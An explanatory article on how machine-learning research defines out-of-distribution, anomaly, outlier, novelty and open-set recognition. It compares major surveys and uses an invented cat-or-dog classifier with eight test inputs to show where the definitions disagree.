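# What "Out-of-Distribution", "Anomaly" and Related Terms Mean in Machine Learning, and How to Classify the Causes of Model Failure

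## What counts as a model failure, and what is a data distribution?

In machine learning, "out-of-distribution" (OOD), "anomaly", "novelty", "outlier" and "distribution shift" are terms for data that differ from the data a model learned from. They are used mostly in research on reliability. A model that does well in the laboratory can do badly in a hospital or a car, often with no visible sign, and researchers have proposed many methods for warning users in time. However, the terms have no agreed definitions, and an input that one paper calls OOD is often treated as an ordinary test case in another. To tell the meanings apart, we need to know what a distribution is and what counts as a failure.

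### Classifiers and their data

Most of this literature concerns classifiers. A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph, and outputs one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "dog". To build one for photographs, engineers collect training data, which consists of photographs paired with their correct labels. A training procedure then adjusts the program's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs mostly match those labels. Given a new photograph, the finished classifier typically computes a score for each label, scales the scores so that they add up to one, and outputs the label with the highest score. Engineers often use that highest score as a confidence score, to decide whether to accept a prediction or set it aside.

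A cat-or-dog classifier has no label for "neither", so it outputs "cat" or "dog" even when given a picture of an airplane. Li, Lu and colleagues point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) that it may do so with high confidence if the airplane shares the features that separate cats from dogs.

To find out how good the classifier is, the builders hold back some labelled photographs, the test data, and count its mistakes on them. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021) sets out the standard reasoning. The builders want to know the true error rate, R(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ y], which is the probability that the classifier h outputs something other than the right label y for a fresh input x. Nobody can compute this rate, because nobody has all the photographs that could turn up. The share of mistakes on the test data estimates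 it, provided the training and test data come from the same source and do not overlap. Even then, the classifier nearly always makes some mistakes.

### From "the same source" to a distribution

The exact version of "the same source" is a joint distribution, written P(X,Y). It gives a probability to every combination of an input X and a label Y. Suppose a collection of 1,000 photographs contains 300 cats indoors, 200 cats outdoors, 100 dogs indoors and 400 dogs outdoors, and let X record nothing but the setting. The probability that a photograph picked at random shows a cat indoors is 0.3. There are two ways to split that number into factors:

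- P(X,Y) = P(X)P(Y|X). The probability of "indoors" is 0.4, and the probability of "cat" given "indoors" is 0.75. Their product is 0.3.
- P(X,Y) = P(Y)P(X|Y). The probability of "cat" is 0.5, and the probability of "indoors" given "cat" is 0.6. Their product is again 0.3.

The factors describe different facts about the world. P(X) describes which inputs turn up, and P(Y|X) describes which label is right for a given input. P(Y) is how common each class is, and P(X|Y) describes what members of a class look like. Most names for kinds of distribution shift (any difference between the training data and the data in use) are based on which factor changed while another stayed the same.

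Whether the relation between label and input has stayed the same depends on what counts as the input. In the lecture notes *Distribution shift*, Wong (2022) takes the case of a place where people photograph cats outdoors more often, and treats it as a change in P(X) alone. This is correct if X is the whole photograph, since a cat on a lawn is still visibly a cat. If X is only the setting, as in the toy collection, P(Y|X) changes too, because "outdoors" has become better evidence for "cat".

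A photograph is a long list of pixel values, and there are so many possible lists that the probability of any particular one is practically zero. Statisticians therefore work with density, which measures how concentrated the probability is around a point. Adding up the density over a region gives the probability of landing in that region, so a small region of high density can hold less probability than a vast region of low density. The density at a point also changes with the units. For example, recording brightness on a logarithmic scale changes the density of every photograph, even though the photographs stay the same. Li and colleagues give both facts as reasons for doubting that low density alone identifies inputs from a different source.

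The support of a distribution is, roughly, the set of inputs where the density is above zero. A photograph of a dog in a wedding dress has low density in most collections but presumably lies inside the support. In an example from Wong's notes, a collection goes from half dogs to nine-tenths dogs, which changes the densities but not the support. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a common correction for a changed P(X), which weights each training example by its probability in the new data divided by its probability in the old. The correction fails for inputs outside the old data's support, where the old probability is zero and the weight is infinite.

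Nobody can inspect the support of a distribution of photographs, because a training set is only a finite sample. If a breed is missing from the sample, that does not prove that the source could never have produced it. The thesis *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) first describes OOD inputs as ones that may lie outside the support, then uses the term for scenarios or classes that the model did not encounter in training. Only the second description can be checked against the training set.

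A further assumption is that examples are "independent and identically distributed" (i.i.d.). "Identically distributed" means that every training and test example comes from the same distribution. Wong writes this as p_train = p_test, and the textbook chapter calls it the default assumption for the problems it discusses. "Independent" means that knowing one example doesn't help predict the next. Ten successive frames of one video are not independent, even if each frame alone could have come from the right distribution.

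The i.i.d. assumption is about the process that produces the data, and a single image doesn't show which process produced it. To call one image "in-distribution", a researcher therefore needs some additional test, and these tests differ from paper to paper. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) says that researchers usually count the official test set as in-distribution by convention, and choose or create another set to count as OOD.

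### Eight inputs to one classifier

Discussions of OOD inputs often conflate three questions: whether the input is unusual, whether the output is wrong, and what made it wrong. The hypothetical example below helps separate them. A classifier has been trained to tell cats from dogs on ordinary pet photographs, a few of which show both animals.

| No. | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A blurred cat | "dog" |
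| 2 | A dog of a breed absent from the training data | "cat" |
| 3 | A fox | "dog" |
| 4 | An airplane | "cat" |
| 5 | A cat beside a dog | "dog" |
| 6 | A cat image that an attacker has altered to cause a mistake | "dog" |
| 7 | An ordinary dog | "cat" |
| 8 | A very odd photograph of a dog | "dog" |

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) already separates model failure from whether an input is in the training distribution. It gives an example in which a hypothetical ape-or-bear classifier receives eight images, each with two labels. The "failure label" is 1 if the classifier's output differs from the true class and 0 otherwise. The "outlier label" is 1 if the image counts as coming from outside the training distribution. Only the failure label depends on the classifier. Guérin and colleagues make the same distinction using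 sets. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs on which it is correct, so retraining a network changes its scope but not the in-distribution set.

Unusual input and wrong output would be interchangeable if they always came together. They do not, and one demonstration by Guérin and colleagues is enough to show it. They took a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and brightened the test images step by step. Accuracy was 93.7% on the originals, then 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% as the brightening grew stronger. If the originals count as usual and the brightest versions as unusual, every combination occurs:

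| | Right output | Wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| **Usual input** | 93.7% of the original images. Invented example: none of the eight, but any plain cat with the output "cat" | 6.3% of the original images. Invented example: 7, and arguably 5 |
| **Unusual input** | 37.9% of the brightest images. Invented example: 8 | 62.1% of the brightest images. Invented example: 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 |

The columns are fairly well defined, but the rows are much less so. Guérin and colleagues ask whether the mildly brightened images, which the network still gets right four times out of five, should count as OOD, and find no principled answer. In the invented list, whether the unfamiliar breed (2) is unusual depends on whether someone is thinking about breeds or only asking if the animal is a dog. The attacked cat (6) may look perfectly normal to a person, but its origin is unusual.

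The cat beside a dog (5) sits in the top row because the training photographs include a few like it. Such images are common in real collections. Li and colleagues studied images in which human annotators had found several valid labels, taken from ImageNet, a large photograph collection with a thousand classes. These images come from the same source as the training data, but several networks were markedly more uncertain about them than about other images from that source. So uncertainty should also be kept separate from unusualness.

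Wrong outputs on usual inputs are the easiest to overlook, because nothing about the input suggests a problem. The clearest examples come from training data. One network that Guérin and colleagues used misclassifies 127 of the 50,000 images it was trained on. To find out how much a perfect OOD detector would help, they used their own labels of which images were OOD to simulate one that never confuses OOD images with ordinary ones. They tested it on 54 combinations of network, ordinary data and unusual data. When the unusual images belonged to new classes, the detector typically still missed more than 7% of the classifier's wrong outputs. With altered images and attacks, it missed more and also rejected many correct outputs.

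The 7% figure depends on the mixture of ordinary and unusual images, so it should not be applied to other mixtures. As the proportion of unusual images falls, a larger share of the mistakes occurs on ordinary images, where this detector never raises an alarm. That share is above zero in any mixture that includes misclassified ordinary images.

### Fault, error and failure

For decades, engineers have had careful vocabulary for describing what made an output wrong. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes failures, errors and faults. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause of an error". A fault can lie dormant for years until an input activates it,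 and many errors never cause a failure.

*Environment and Distribution Shift* mentions a smart cat door, which uses a classifier to let only cats in, and this system can illustrate the terms. Suppose someone mislabels a batch of fluffy white dogs as "cat" in the training data. Training on these labels leaves a fault in the classifier's parameters, which has no effect as long as only brown dogs come by. When a fluffy white dog arrives, the scores inside the classifier shift towards "cat" (an error), and the classifier outputs "cat" (a failure of the classifier). In the scheme of Avižienis and colleagues, the failure of a component is a fault in the system that contains it. The flap opens and the dog walks in, so the door has failed too. If the door also checked for a tag on the collar, the flap would stay shut and the door would not fail.

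Whether the fox (3) counts as a failure depends on which system one is judging. The model's output, "dog", is wrong, but it keeps the door closed, which is what the owner wants. The written specification doesn't settle the question, because a specification that asks for one of two labels doesn't mention foxes, and "dog" complies with it. Avižienis and colleagues measure failure against what the system is for, so a specification can itself be at fault, and they accept that some failures are therefore disputable. Whether the cat beside a dog (5) is a failure is surely disputable in this way.

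People can also disagree about causes, which is why the definition of a fault includes the words "adjudged or hypothesized". The attacker's alteration of the cat image (6) is an external fault, but on this account an external fault can cause harm only if an internal fault, called a vulnerability, allows it to. It is therefore correct to blame either the attacker or the classifier. For the ordinary dog (7), the output alone is not enough to tell whether bad labels, too little training or something else caused it.

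Machine-learning papers do not keep to this vocabulary. Mohseni and colleagues sort wrong predictions into generalisation error, distributional error and adversarial error, all of which Avižienis and colleagues would call failures of the classifier. The term "out-of-model-scope" already has two meanings. Guérin and colleagues use it for inputs on which the output is wrong. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) uses it for inputs for which the network's internal state lacks the features that its output has been shown to rely on. This second meaning is closer to an error in the engineers' sense, because a network in that state could still produce the right answer by luck.

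For comparing papers, the most useful definition of "failure" is an output that is wrong for the system's intended task, whatever the input looked like. A cause of failure is whatever made the output wrong. Seven of the eight outputs are failures by this definition, if we count the cat beside a dog, and they do not all have the same cause.

A claim to detect "OOD inputs" rarely covers all seven. Much of the research on OOD detection tests methods on classes absent from training. Jaeger and colleagues report that all of it does, but Guérin and colleagues, who also describe a large body of such work, cite other studies that used noise, rain or attacks instead. In the invented list, a test on new classes covers the fox and the airplane. If the new classes are all remote from pets, it covers only the airplane, and an excellent score doesn't show how the method would handle the blurred cat, the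 altered cat or the ordinary dog.

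## What do anomaly, outlier, novelty and out-of-distribution mean in the main surveys?

Researchers may call the same test out-of-distribution detection, novelty detection or open-set recognition, and they also use the same names for different tests. Three surveys from the early 2020s try to organize this vocabulary. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann et al., 2021) starts with how probable an input is. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang et al., 2021) starts with the task a detector has to do. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei et al., 2021) focuses more on what the training set contains and how each field runs its tests. Because the surveys sort different things (inputs, tasks and training sets), they often give the same word different meanings.

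### Anomalies as improbable inputs

Ruff and colleagues open with a loose definition, on which an anomaly "deviates considerably from some concept of normality", and then make it exact. Their concept of normality is a probability distribution, written P⁺, that describes normal behaviour in the task at hand. For a bank it would describe legitimate card payments. For the cat-or-dog classifier, we can take it to describe ordinary pet photographs. If p⁺(x) is the density of this distribution at an input x, the set of anomalies is

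A = {x : p⁺(x) ≤ τ},

where the threshold τ is low enough that normal data rarely fall into A.

Ordinary pet photographs can still fall into A. If someone chooses τ so that one in a hundred does, that one is an anomaly, even though no attacker, new animal or broken camera was involved.

The definition also relies on what Ruff and colleagues call the concentration assumption, which is that most normal data lie in a limited region, however far the tails of the distribution extend. For example, about 95% of a standard bell curve lies between −1.96 and 1.96, although the curve never reaches zero. Anomalies need not be concentrated anywhere. Almost nobody knows P⁺, except in a few settings such as those governed by laws of physics, so a detector has to use an estimate. Even with a perfect estimate, whether a point belongs to A would depend on the units of measurement, for the reason Li and colleagues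 give about density.

Ruff and colleagues also report that some works distinguish between anomalies, outliers and novelties, while others treat the terms as synonyms. All three are inputs in low-probability regions of P⁺, but an anomaly comes from a different distribution, an outlier is a rare sample from P⁺ itself, and a novelty comes from a new region of a P⁺ that is changing over time. If P⁺ describes cats, a dog is an anomaly, a cat of a rare breed such as the LaPerm is an outlier, and a cat of a new breed is a novelty. Analysts are often looking for anomalies, such as a patient who survives a disease for unusually long. They tend to remove outliers as noise, and they respond to novelties by updating the model.

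Ruff and colleagues then drop the split. They argue that the methods for finding all three are essentially the same, and they call every member of A an anomaly. Some later papers keep the split and credit it to them. *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection in Computer Vision and Beyond* (2022) adopts it with horses instead of cats as the example, so a zebra is an anomaly, a Falabella (a small breed) is an outlier and a new breed is a novelty. So a paper that follows "Ruff et al." on the meaning of "anomaly" may be using either the broad sense or the narrow one.

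Dropping the split makes sense for someone who builds detectors, because the split depends on facts that a photograph does not contain. The dog of an unfamiliar breed (2) is an outlier if the breed has always existed but is rare, and a novelty if breeders created it after the photographers collected the training data. The picture could be the same in both cases. A different origin also does not by itself make a picture an anomaly. A computer-generated picture of a cat comes from a different process than a real photograph, but it lies outside A if it is just as probable under P⁺.

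The review adds a definition precise enough to dispute. Olteanu, Rossi and Yger (2023), in *Meta-survey on outlier and anomaly detection*, read 25 general surveys and consider this one the first to give a precise mathematical definition. Earlier authors mostly quoted plain-English definitions, such as the statistician Hawkins's remark that an outlier deviates enough to "arouse suspicions that it was generated by a different mechanism".

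### Point, contextual, collective, sensory and semantic anomalies

Another division concerns what an input is anomalous in relation to. Olteanu and colleagues trace it to a much-cited survey that Chandola and colleagues published in 2009, and Ruff and colleagues take it over:

- A point anomaly is a single input that is strange taken alone, such as an illegal transaction or a photograph of a damaged product.
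- A contextual anomaly is strange only in its context. A price of one dollar for an Apple share might have been normal before 1997 and would be an anomaly in 2021. Here P⁺ becomes a conditional distribution, P(X|T), where T is a context such as the date.
- A collective anomaly, or group anomaly, is a set of related inputs that is strange as a set, even if each member would pass alone.

The smart cat door can produce all of these. An airplane in front of the camera is a point anomaly. A sunlit picture of a cat is normal at noon but a contextual anomaly at midnight, when it suggests that the clock or the camera has gone wrong. A hundred identical pictures of a cat within a minute would be a collective anomaly, even if each picture looked normal on its own. The camera may have frozen. The eight invented inputs come without times or neighbours, so only the term "point anomaly" can apply to them.

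Ruff and colleagues add two more types, which have become important since deep neural networks became the main method of image recognition. A sensory anomaly differs in low-level features such as edges and textures, like a cut in a carpet. A semantic anomaly differs in what the image is about, such as a dog among cats. In their illustration, a white cat is closer to the dog, pixel by pixel, than to the other cats, so a detector that compares pixels could find the cut in the carpet but miss the dog. Detecting the dog requires features such as whiskers and slit pupils, which are hard to learn from unlabelled data.

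### Five tasks and four dichotomies

Yang and colleagues sort tasks, not inputs. They cover anomaly detection, novelty detection, open-set recognition, OOD detection and outlier detection, and they separate these with four dichotomies, which one can put as questions:

1. Is the detector meant to find covariate shift, where the inputs change but the relation of label to input stays the same, or new-class shift, which Yang and colleagues call semantic shift?
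2. Do the normal data belong to one class or to several?
3. Must the system also classify the normal inputs?
4. Does the system learn from a training set and then meet new inputs (inductive), or does it receive all the data at once (transductive)?

Anomaly detection has two types, which differ in the kind of shift they look for. Sensory anomaly detection looks for covariate shift, and semantic anomaly detection looks for new classes. Yang and colleagues group novelty detection with semantic anomaly detection. If the system must also tell several known classes apart, the task becomes open-set recognition or OOD detection.

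Yang and colleagues note that outlier detection differs from the other tasks in their framework. It is transductive, meaning that the analyst has one contaminated collection and wants to find the odd items in it, whatever kind of shift produced them. One can build a test from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by taking images of a single digit and mixing in a small fraction of the others. "In-distribution" here means only "like the majority of this collection".

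Covariate shift and new-class shift can also occur together. An infrared photograph of a fox differs from the training data in both ways. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats them as two independent axes, which seems better than making each input count as only one or the other.

Yang and colleagues equate novelty with semantic anomaly, which reverses the usage that Ruff and colleagues report. In that usage, when the normal class is "cat", a cat of a new breed is a novelty, while a dog is an anomaly and not a novelty. Yang and colleagues would call the dog a novelty because it belongs to a new class, but they would not call the cat of a new breed one.

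#### Open-set recognition and OOD detection

In open-set recognition, a classifier learns only some of the classes and must then classify inputs from those classes and reject inputs from the rest. For example, researchers may train a network on four of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 and test whether it rejects images from the other six. Salehi and colleagues describe the general case as training on K classes out of N.

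Yang and colleagues think that open-set recognition and OOD detection tackle the same problem and differ mostly by custom. Researchers in open-set recognition usually split the classes of one dataset, as in the CIFAR-10 example, while those in OOD detection usually keep one dataset whole and take the unknown inputs from others, such as SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. Researchers in open-set recognition also avoid extra training data because they want a theoretical bound on the risk from unknown inputs, whereas some OOD detection methods train on collected examples of unknown things. OOD detection also covers more kinds of task, including classifying images that have several labels.

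#### Which distribution?

An input is out-of-distribution only relative to a particular distribution. Yang and colleagues write that for most tasks this should be the "label distribution", so an OOD input has a label that does not occur in the training data. By this definition, the fox (3) is OOD and the blurred cat (1) is not, however bad the blur.

They express the condition as P(Y) ≠ P′(Y), where P is the training distribution and P′ the distribution of the test inputs. This formula is looser than their definition in words, because it also covers label shift, such as a rise in the share of dogs with no new class. Their ban on overlapping labels makes the intended meaning clear, but anyone who copies only the formula will count label shift as OOD. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that process both images and text, uses a stricter condition that the training and test labels have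 no member in common. That excludes label shift. Taken literally, it also excludes any test set that mixes foxes with cats, which is what a deployed classifier would face.

#### "Cannot or does not want to generalize"

Yang and colleagues give a second definition, in which OOD detection looks for inputs to which the model "cannot or does not want to generalize". "Want" presumably refers to the people who build or use the model. Most of them expect an image classifier to handle blur, odd lighting or a new camera, so a detector that rejects every blurred cat makes the classifier less useful. They don't expect a classifier with two labels to identify a fox if neither label is "fox".

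Other applications have stricter requirements. A game-playing program may be useless outside the environment it learned in, and a hospital may want predictions only for scans that match the training data exactly. Yang and colleagues accept that "distribution" should refer to the inputs in such cases. The condition becomes P(X) ≠ P′(X), and the detector should reject an unfamiliar kind of scan even if it shows a familiar disease.

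Under the second definition, whether an input is OOD depends on a decision about the system's use. Two hospitals could run the same model on the same scan, disagree about whether the scan is OOD, and both be right. This dependence is useful for deciding what a detector should reject, because someone has to write down which changes the classifier is expected to handle. It seems like a defect if "OOD" is supposed to name a property of data.

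The word "cannot" is harder to interpret, because what a model can do varies from one model to the next. Read literally, it would cover even the ordinary dog (7), because this classifier gets it wrong. "OOD" would then mean nearly the same as what Guérin and colleagues call "out-of-model-scope". Yang and colleagues do not pursue this reading, and their survey focuses on new classes.

### Clean and contaminated training sets

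Salehi and colleagues distinguish anomaly detection from novelty detection by the training data. In novelty detection every training sample is normal, while in anomaly detection nobody has filtered the data, so it may include a few abnormal samples. They give the example of measurements in physics, where noise is unavoidable. An anomaly detection method therefore has to identify the normal samples during training, and it can use the rarity of abnormal ones to do so.

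Suppose two people each train a program to recognise cats. One uses a thousand photographs checked by hand, and the other downloads a thousand without noticing that a dozen show foxes. By this definition, the first person is doing novelty detection and the second is doing anomaly detection. Even if both programs are later tested on the same photograph of a fox, which term applies depends on the training photographs.

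Salehi and colleagues describe novelty detection as the extreme case of open-set recognition, in which there is only one known class (K = 1) and the system must detect everything else. For classification into several classes, they treat OOD detection as essentially the same problem as open-set recognition, much as Yang and colleagues do. They acknowledge that researchers use the names interchangeably, and they review methods for anomaly and novelty detection in a single section.

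Their distinction matters when choosing a method, because a method that treats every training sample as normal may learn to accept foxes from the second collection. However, other authors use different words for the same distinction. *An Open-Access Benchmark of Statistical and Machine-Learning Anomaly Detection Methods* (2025), which concerns batteries, uses "outlier detection" for training on contaminated data, "novelty detection" for training on clean data, and "anomaly detection" for both. In their 2020 survey, Carreño, Inza and colleagues use "outlier" for unlabelled data and "anomaly" for labelled data. That is close to the reverse of what Salehi and colleagues mean by anomaly detection. Olteanu and colleagues, who discuss the 2020 survey, report that they found this distinction between labelled and unlabelled data nowhere else.

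### The definitions side by side

The table gives the meaning of each term in the three surveys. A dash marks a term that Ruff and colleagues do not include in their comparison of anomaly, outlier and novelty.

| Term | Ruff and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Salehi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly | Any input of low density under P⁺. In the narrower usage that they report, one from another distribution | Sensory: an input with covariate shift. Semantic: an input from a new class | A sample that departs from normal data, where the training set may contain some such samples |
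| Outlier | Same as anomaly. Narrower usage: a rare product of P⁺ | An item markedly different from the others in a given collection, through either kind of shift | Not separated from anomaly |
| Novelty | Same as anomaly. Narrower usage: an input from a new region of a changing P⁺ | Same as semantic anomaly | A sample that departs from normal data, where the training set is clean |
| Open-set recognition | – | Classify known classes and reject new ones, usually within one dataset | Train on K of N classes, then classify those and detect the rest |
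| Out-of-distribution | – | With a label absent from training. Second definition: an input to which the model "cannot or does not want to generalize" | Semantically different from the training classes. Tests usually take such inputs from another dataset |

"Novelty" varies most in meaning. It can refer to a change in the world, a new class or a clean training set, so readers can hardly tell what "our method improves novelty detection" means without looking up the experiment.

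### The eight inputs under each survey

The verdicts below come from applying the surveys' definitions to the eight invented inputs, which the surveys do not discuss. When Ruff and colleagues' definition is applied here, P⁺ is the distribution of ordinary pet photographs. Yang and colleagues' definition has two columns, one for the rule about labels and one for an owner who wants predictions only on inputs from the training distribution.

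| Input | Ruff and colleagues | Yang and colleagues, by label | Yang and colleagues, strict owner | Salehi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Blurred cat | Anomaly if such blur is rare | Not OOD | OOD | Unclear |
| 2. Dog of an unfamiliar breed | Anomaly if the breed is rare | Not OOD | Depends on the source | Not OOD |
| 3. Fox | Anomaly | OOD | OOD | OOD |
| 4. Airplane | Anomaly | OOD | OOD | OOD |
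| 5. Cat beside a dog | Depends on the threshold | Not OOD | Not OOD | Not OOD |
| 6. Altered cat | Depends on its density | Not OOD | OOD | Unclear |
| 7. Ordinary dog | Normal | Not OOD | Not OOD | Not OOD |
| 8. Odd photograph of a dog | Anomaly | Not OOD | Depends on the source | Not OOD |

The columns match for the fox, the airplane and the ordinary dog. None of them flags the ordinary dog, even though the classifier gets it wrong.

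The blurred cat causes the most serious conflict, because the choice of definition changes a detector's score. Yang and colleagues would call it a sensory anomaly in a task that looks for covariate shift, but it is not OOD by their main definition. If a detector raises an alarm for this picture, an experimenter who follows Ruff and colleagues scores the alarm as correct, and one who follows the label rule scores it as a false alarm.

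Researchers have scored such images both ways. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) reports that a handful of studies count all images with covariate shift as in-distribution, others count them all as OOD, and some newer ones divide them by their own rules. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) includes covariate shift among the things to detect, as the strict owner would. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) counts shifted images of known classes as in-distribution, and its experiments show that leading detectors of the time easily mistook them for OOD data, a result the other convention would count as correct.

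Whether the unfamiliar breed (2) is OOD depends on how specific the labels are. If the classifier had to name breeds, the same dog would belong to a new class, and Yang and colleagues would call it OOD.

The altered cat (6) is an adversarial input, meaning one altered on purpose to cause a mistake. Yang and colleagues list such inputs under covariate shift, so the cat is in-distribution under the label rule. For Ruff and colleagues, the answer depends on whether the alteration moves the image into a region of low density, which nobody can check directly. Salehi and colleagues give no clear answer. In their text, OOD data are semantically different from the training classes, which an altered cat is not. But their overview figure describes an OOD distribution as one with "a degree of change" from the training data, and a collection of altered or blurred cats would fit that description. They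 mention adversarial robustness, but as something that future methods will need.

The picture of the cat beside the dog (5) counts as "not OOD" mainly because both animals belong to known classes. The picture is difficult because the classifier can give only one label, and none of these definitions addresses that.

### What 25 surveys agree on

Olteanu and colleagues looked for agreement more systematically than anyone else covered here. They used two academic search engines to find surveys of outliers or anomalies, which returned 492 papers, and added a few more from the reference lists. Of these, 56 claimed to be general surveys. They kept 25 after removing 13 that contained plagiarism and others that added little.

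They find that surveys broadly agree on sorting anomalies by what produced them (a mistake in the data or a real event of interest), by the type of data, and by whether they are point, contextual or collective. This last division is so familiar that many surveys use it without comment.

There is less agreement on the words. Many authors treat "anomaly" and "outlier" as synonyms. Olteanu and colleagues, following a textbook by Aggarwal, suggest that "outlier" may be kept for large deviations and "anomaly" for extreme ones, which makes the difference one of degree. They also say there is comparatively broad agreement on the three-way split in the review by Ruff and colleagues. That seems overstated, because Ruff and colleagues do not use the split themselves, and Salehi and colleagues, whose survey is also among the 25, define two of the three words differently.

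Olteanu and colleagues also find disagreement about "local" and "global" outliers. A global outlier is supposed to be odd compared with all the data, and a local one only compared with its neighbours. They point out that this is paradoxical, because the neighbours are by definition the most similar points, so a point that differs greatly from them must differ from everything else too. The paradox is resolved by using one criterion to choose the comparison group and another to judge oddness. For example, if pets are grouped by species and compared by weight, a nine-kilogram cat is odd among cats but unremarkable among pets in general, because many dogs weigh that much. A local outlier of this kind is hard to tell from a contextual anomaly, and at least one of the 25 surveys replaces one distinction with the other.

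### Have newer papers settled on one scheme?

In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) suggest that the field has partly consolidated. They updated the framework of Yang and colleagues for vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text. They also counted papers at leading conferences and journals, up to June 2024, that apply such models to one of the five tasks. They found 13 papers on OOD detection, six on sensory anomaly detection, two on semantic anomaly or novelty detection, one on outlier detection and none on open-set recognition. They conclude that open-set recognition has merged into OOD detection, where researchers now also split the classes of a single dataset.

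The count is good evidence of which names researchers put on their papers in one branch of image research, but weaker evidence that they agree on what the names mean. Miyai and colleagues themselves give "OOD" a new meaning. They work mainly with CLIP, a vision-language model that can sort images into any classes a user types in. CLIP was trained on so many images that "different from the training data" is not a useful test, so they count an input as OOD if it belongs to none of the classes on the user's list. A fox is OOD for the list "cat, dog" even if CLIP was trained on thousands of fox images, and it stops being OOD when the user adds "fox".

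Papers from 2025 and 2026 still disagree about whether these terms are synonyms. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) treats anomaly detection and OOD detection as equivalent, but notes that their assumptions differ. *Data Quality Assessments* (2026) lists outlier analysis, novelty detection and OOD detection as other names for anomaly detection or variations of it. *Unified Taxonomy for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection using Deep Learning* (2026) says that anomalies, novelties and outliers are fundamentally different concepts, though people often mistake anomalies for the other two.

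The surveys also disagree about whether changed images of known classes are OOD. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), a survey organised by task, defines OOD inputs as those that belong to no training category. *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) uses the broader phrase "inputs that differ from its training data", although it also divides test sets into unseen classes that resemble the known ones and datasets with very different content. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) counts both covariate shift and new classes as OOD, and it treats adversarial changes as covariate shift. The altered cat is therefore OOD under its definition but not under the label rule of Yang and colleagues, even though both works classify the attack as covariate shift.

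Some papers use these terms differently from the surveys. *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) describes a system that examines tissue for damage and has learned several kinds of damage from labelled examples. It calls known kinds "ID anomalies" and unknown kinds "OOD anomalies". In the surveys, "normal" and "in-distribution" mostly cover the same data, but here damaged tissue is in-distribution if the system has learned that kind of damage.

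*SNAD* (2026), a paper from a project that searches for unusual objects in the sky, notes that astronomy has no consensus on these terms. The project uses "outlier" for anything that an algorithm scores as unusual and "anomaly" only for objects of scientific interest. An artefact in a catalogue can therefore be an outlier without being an anomaly. A better algorithm would not change that, because astronomers decide which objects are of interest.

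*Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization* (2026) treats novelty detection as a statistical test. The null hypothesis is that a new observation comes from the same distribution as the reference data, and the alternative is that it comes from a different one. If the reference data are cats, a dog is a novelty. Ruff and colleagues reported a narrow usage in 2021 in which the dog would be an anomaly and a new breed of cat would be a novelty.

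## Why do research papers define these words differently?

The words come from fields that started with different problems and compared their data with different things. Later, researchers used the words for different purposes, sometimes borrowed them carelessly, and tested their methods on different image collections. Published papers document the origins and the test collections well, but the claim that a particular purpose or habit led to a particular definition is mostly an inference.

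### Separate origins

The study of outliers began in statistics. The usual reference is a 1969 article by Frank Grubbs. *Grubbs' Test for Outliers*, a page in NIST's statistics handbook, cites it as a source of the test. Grubbs had already called the problem of outliers an old one in 1950, in *Sample Criteria for Testing Outlying Observations*.

For Grubbs (1974), in *Procedures for Detecting Outlying Observations in Samples*, an outlier is an observation that appears to deviate markedly from the other members of its sample. To test the largest of n values, one subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation of the sample:

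T = (xₙ − x̄) / s.

One of his examples uses ten breaking strengths of copper wire, in pounds: 568, 570, 570, 570, 572, 572, 572, 578, 584 and 596. The mean is 575.2 and the standard deviation is 8.70, so T for the largest value is 2.39. If all ten values came from one normal distribution, a T this large would occur less than 5% of the time, and Grubbs recommends an investigation. A quicker test, which uses only the gaps between values, narrowly fails to reject 596 at the 5% level. Grubbs prefers T, but even with ten numbers, whether 596 is rejected depends on the test.

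This procedure has no training set. The suspect value is part of the sample and even contributes to the mean. The surveys still describe outlier detection this way, as a search within one contaminated dataset.

Open-set recognition comes from computer vision. Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, trace the idea to evaluations of face recognition, where a system compares a face with a gallery of known people. Some faces have no match in the gallery, so the system needs a way to answer "nobody". Scheirer and colleagues extended this to objects in general and gave what they believed was the first formal definition. They also proposed a measure of how open a problem is:

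openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes / (testing classes + target classes)).

The target classes are the ones the system has to identify. The cat-or-dog classifier has two target classes and two training classes. If the test includes foxes and airplanes as well as cats and dogs, there are four testing classes, and openness is 1 − √(4/6), or about 18%. If the test contains only cats and dogs, openness is zero even if the pictures are blurred, because an input is unknown in this sense only if its class was not in the training data.

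"Out-of-distribution detection" is the newest of the three names. Salehi and colleagues credit it to Hendrycks and Gimpel's *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016). Ahmed and Courville, in *Detecting Semantic Anomalies* (2020), name both that paper and a 2016 paper on AI safety by Amodei and colleagues. Hendrycks and Gimpel ask whether a test example comes from a different distribution than the training data, without referring to the rest of a sample or to a list of classes.

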